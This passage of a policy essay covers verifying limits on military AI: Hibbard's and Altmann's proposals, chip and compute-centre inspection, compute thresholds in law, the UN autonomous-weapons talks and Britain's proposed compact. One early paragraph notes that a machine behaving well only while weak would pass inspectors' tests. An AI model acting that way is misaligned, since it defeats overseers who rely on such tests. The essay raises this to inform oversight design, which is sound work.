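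A machine could understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its recognition program rewards. Hibbard's better point was that the same argument works against any goal a machine can measure. He had already objected that Yudkowsky's goals were undefined. Neither man had a rule that avoided both problems.

The argument went on for years. Yudkowsky returned to it in *Magical Categories*, where tiny smiley faces had replaced the mannequins. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. But Hibbard (2006) wrote that he had moved beyond the idea of hard-wiring a machine to recognise human expressions, so he had given up at least part of the original rule.

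Yudkowsky's objection also applies to inspections, because a machine that behaves well only while it is weak would pass the inspectors' tests. The objection does not weaken the rest of the plan. A government could replace "human happiness" with another goal, or with a flat ban, and the chip controls would be no more or less effective. The proposed treaty on military use does not depend on the machine's goal either.

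### Altmann's preventive arms control

Altmann had worked since the 1980s on sensors for checking disarmament agreements. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), he argued for preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits before anyone deploys a weapon. Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missiles with several warheads had each made the Cold War more dangerous, and the superpowers found it very hard to agree on reductions once they had them. Most of the study is about nanotechnology, but it also covers armed robots. He thought their dangers had little to do with nanotechnology, except that it would supply the computing power.

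He judged each technology by three groups of criteria:

1. Would it undermine arms-control treaties or the laws of war?
2. Would it make war more likely, start an arms race or spread to other countries?
3. Would it endanger people, the environment or society, mainly in peacetime?

Armed autonomous vehicles did badly on all three. Altmann thought machines were at least ten years from being able to tell a civilian from a soldier or notice that someone wants to surrender. Like Gubrud, he worried about robots facing each other at close range, where a misread movement could start a war. Even in peacetime, the vehicles might crash while patrolling.

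Altmann proposed banning reusable, armed, mobile systems without crews, starting at the development stage. He chose "without crews" over "autonomous" because a remotely controlled vehicle looks the same as an autonomous one, and an army could secretly convert one into the other. This rule is easy to check, but it doesn't match the danger well. It would have covered the American Predator drone when it carried missiles, although people flew it by remote control. It would have exempted cruise missiles, because armies use them only once and many already had them. It would also have exempted the Israeli Harpy, which destroys itself along with its target, even though the Harpy is far more autonomous than a Predator.

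Altmann proposed an even simpler limit for small robots, a ban on nearly all mobile machines below a minimum size of somewhere between 20 and 50 centimetres. It would apply to civilians as well as armies, with exceptions for jobs such as surgery, inspecting pipes and searching collapsed buildings. Inspectors could check mostly by eye, but he wanted them to carry portable microscopes in case someone built robots too small to see.

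A limit on a robot's size would be much easier to check than a ban based on purpose, because inspectors could measure the robot. Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* describes an "inner space" treaty, modelled on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, that would allow peaceful nanotechnology but forbid its use for mass destruction. Inspectors enforcing that treaty would have to work out the intention behind a piece of research.

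If governments refused to ban armed robots, Altmann wanted to count them under the 1990 treaty that capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in Europe. Its definitions did not mention crews, so a robot tank would count as a tank. A robot that weighed less than 16.5 tonnes and had a small enough gun might not count, so he proposed new categories to cover such robots. Russia left the treaty in 2023 and NATO's members suspended it, so it can no longer be used this way. Meanwhile, armed drones have spread to dozens of countries, an outcome that preventive arms control was meant to avoid.

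Altmann thought the United States could be the first to show restraint in military nanotechnology. It was spending 4 to 10 times as much in the field as the rest of the world combined, so it could hold back for a while without falling behind, and use the time to negotiate. This was a reasonable argument about nanotechnology in 2005, but it would be much harder to make about AI in 2026, with China close behind.

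### What an inspector can see

A limit is only as good as the evidence an inspector can collect. Four places to look support quite different limits:

| What the inspector examines | Limits this can support | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon's body | Bans or caps on armed vehicles without crews, and on very small robots | Whether a person approves each attack |
| A weapon's software | Very little before use | What the owner will install next |
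| A chip factory | A register of advanced chips, or a cap on their number | What buyers do with the chips |
| A large computing centre | A cap on large training runs | Whether the work is for an army |

Inspectors have a good record of checking weapons' hardware. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors had a physical difference to look for. Robots are harder to check because their parts are often interchangeable. An army could replace the mechanical arm on a rescue robot with a gun, so Altmann wanted to cap the number of unarmed military robots as well.

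Software is the main obstacle to checking limits on military AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon's behaviour, not its appearance, makes it autonomous. South Korea's sentry gun had already shown how hard autonomy is to judge from outside. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) doubts that inspectors could confirm which AI model a weapon uses, because the owner can easily change the software. Altmann considered a rule requiring human approval of each shot practically impossible to verify, since no army would let foreigners read its weapons' code and any reading would soon be out of date.

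He still wanted the rule. He pointed out that most laws of war cannot be checked in advance, and that people judge afterwards whether an army obeyed them. This is a sensible defence, but it depends on someone keeping records and releasing them, and the Pentagon has yet to publish its findings on Minab.

Chip factories are a much better place to look, as Hibbard realised. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because hidden data centres would be hard to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could start visiting chip factories, warehouses and data centres now, though inspections would need many people and could not be continuous.

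Counting chips helps to limit AGI or superintelligence if building them takes enormous numbers of chips, but it does almost nothing to limit autonomous weapons. A drone can pick out a vehicle with one small, cheap processor, and treaty inspectors could not track every processor of that kind.

### Inside a computing centre

At a large computing centre, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared list, read activity logs and check the centre's total computing speed, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is to distinguish fuel for a power station from material for a bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that computation leaves no such physical trace.

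One way round this is to examine how the chips work together. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished one takes far fewer. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow inspectors to restrict the connections between chips so that a data centre could answer users' questions but not train a large model. If no check was good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Hibbard's control for chips working on a single problem relied on the same difference.

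His version would require every country to trust the control inside the chip, even countries that suspect the manufacturer of spying on them. He did not discuss this weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would leave evidence of what the centre had done without requiring rivals to trust each other's processors.

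Mathematical proofs could in principle show that a particular model had produced a particular answer, without revealing the model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one such proof took more than 13 minutes for a fairly small model. A service that answers millions of questions a day could not prove every answer at that speed, though inspectors might check a random sample.

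None of these methods would enforce the treaty Hibbard wanted, because an inspector who measures a machine's speed can't tell whether its work is military. To make his prohibition checkable, governments would have to keep armies away from all large computing centres, including commercial ones, which no major power is likely to accept.

Altmann expected armies to resist inspection in any case, because secrecy and the use of new technology are central to how they prepare for war. He concluded that if only very intrusive inspections could contain the new weapons, countries might eventually have to stop relying on national armed forces and build an international authority with a monopoly on force. Gubrud had reached a similar conclusion. It is logical, but it makes solving the inspection problem depend on the far bigger task of creating such an authority.

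Existing treaties offer mixed guidance on how to check limits. The convention on chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection at short notice if they suspect cheating, but no member has ever done so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar power for data centres. The treaty on biological weapons, which Joy admired, has no formal verification.

### Operations per second and total operations

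Hibbard's 10¹⁵ looks tiny beside the 10²⁵ in today's European law, but the two numbers measure different things. His is a speed, like kilometres per hour. The European number is a total, like the distance a car has travelled. To compare them, one has to multiply the speed by the time the machine runs:

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | 4 × 10¹³ | About 7,900 years |
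| A machine at Hibbard's threshold | 10¹⁵ | About 317 years |
| A million PlayStation 2 consoles | 6 × 10¹⁵ | About 53 years |
| 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 10¹⁹ | About 12 days |

These times assume that every machine runs at full speed, which never happens in practice. An H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. A single chip can therefore reach the speed at which Hibbard would have brought in inspectors. He had expected ordinary chips to stop improving at around 10¹² operations a second, but a PlayStation 5 is about ten times faster than that.

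Inspectors can apply a limit on computing speed in advance by counting chips, but it also covers many harmless machines. A limit on total operations singles out the large training runs that worry people, but inspectors can't determine the total just by examining a building. They have to monitor the computing for weeks or trust the developer's records, and a developer can spread the work over several sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) allows for either kind of limit but leaves consumer chips for later research, so it doesn't resolve cases like Saddam Hussein's games consoles.

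An order that President Biden issued in October 2023 is the closest any government has come to Hibbard's measure. It required American companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, 100,000 times Hibbard's figure, and any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which special rules apply to an AI system. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce its risks. In 2025, California set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the developers it requires to publish safety plans. These laws show that governments can write a number like Hibbard's into a rule and that companies will work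 under it.

These rules do not limit military AI. The European act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and most of the duties fall on companies that have a commercial reason to cooperate because they want to sell their models. There is still no treaty like the one Hibbard proposed on military use.

Computing thresholds also go out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in seven months at the fast end. Regulators can keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover more and more developers. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model, thresholds would stop working.

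Developers can also stay below a threshold by shifting computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training computation, and that none imposes duties on running the finished model. A model that can spend longer on each answer or make many attempts might need only 10²⁴ training operations to do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that combines both kinds of computation, which would be more accurate but would give inspectors even more to monitor.

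Hibbard's cruder rule has an advantage here because it applied to any fast machine that learned, whether its owner was training it or using it. Armies mostly use AI rather than train it, so a rule that covers only training doesn't reach them.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, but left open whether it would be binding. By September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries considered the draft good enough to start negotiating, and a year later 76 did.

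The experts finished on 5 September 2026. Their text affirms that armies need human judgement and control to comply with international law, and restricts weapons that can't comply. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version leaves out design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

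Inspectors would have relied mainly on development-stage limits and traceability. Altmann wanted limits to begin at the development stage, when inspectors could still visit laboratories and test ranges. His answer to the problem of unreadable software was to judge attacks afterwards. That is difficult without traceability, which means being able to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something.

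The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. They gave themselves two more years to develop an agreement and left open whether it would be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

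Supporters could negotiate elsewhere. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. Altmann had recommended going ahead without the United States if necessary, as with the 1997 ban on landmines, which he thought had some political effect in Washington even though the United States never joined. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, but it gives nobody the right to inspect the countries that stay out, which would probably include those with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

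A ban that nobody can verify may still be worth having. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely kept to it. But blinding lasers were never very important to them. If generals come to believe that autonomous weapons decide battles, they will worry much more about a rival's secret software.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the summit's dates as 27–28 November 2027.

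10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The technology should do good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". In current diplomacy, the independent checks come closest to Hibbard's inspectors, though he wanted his to work inside the design teams and have legal backing.

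None of the four aims mentions armed forces or sets a compute threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those may be more specific. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute has warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company had run the agreed tests without knowing whether a system that passed them was safe.

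The United States may not want a compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The American counterpart to Britain's institute also has too small a budget to pay for many inspectors. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts it at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.
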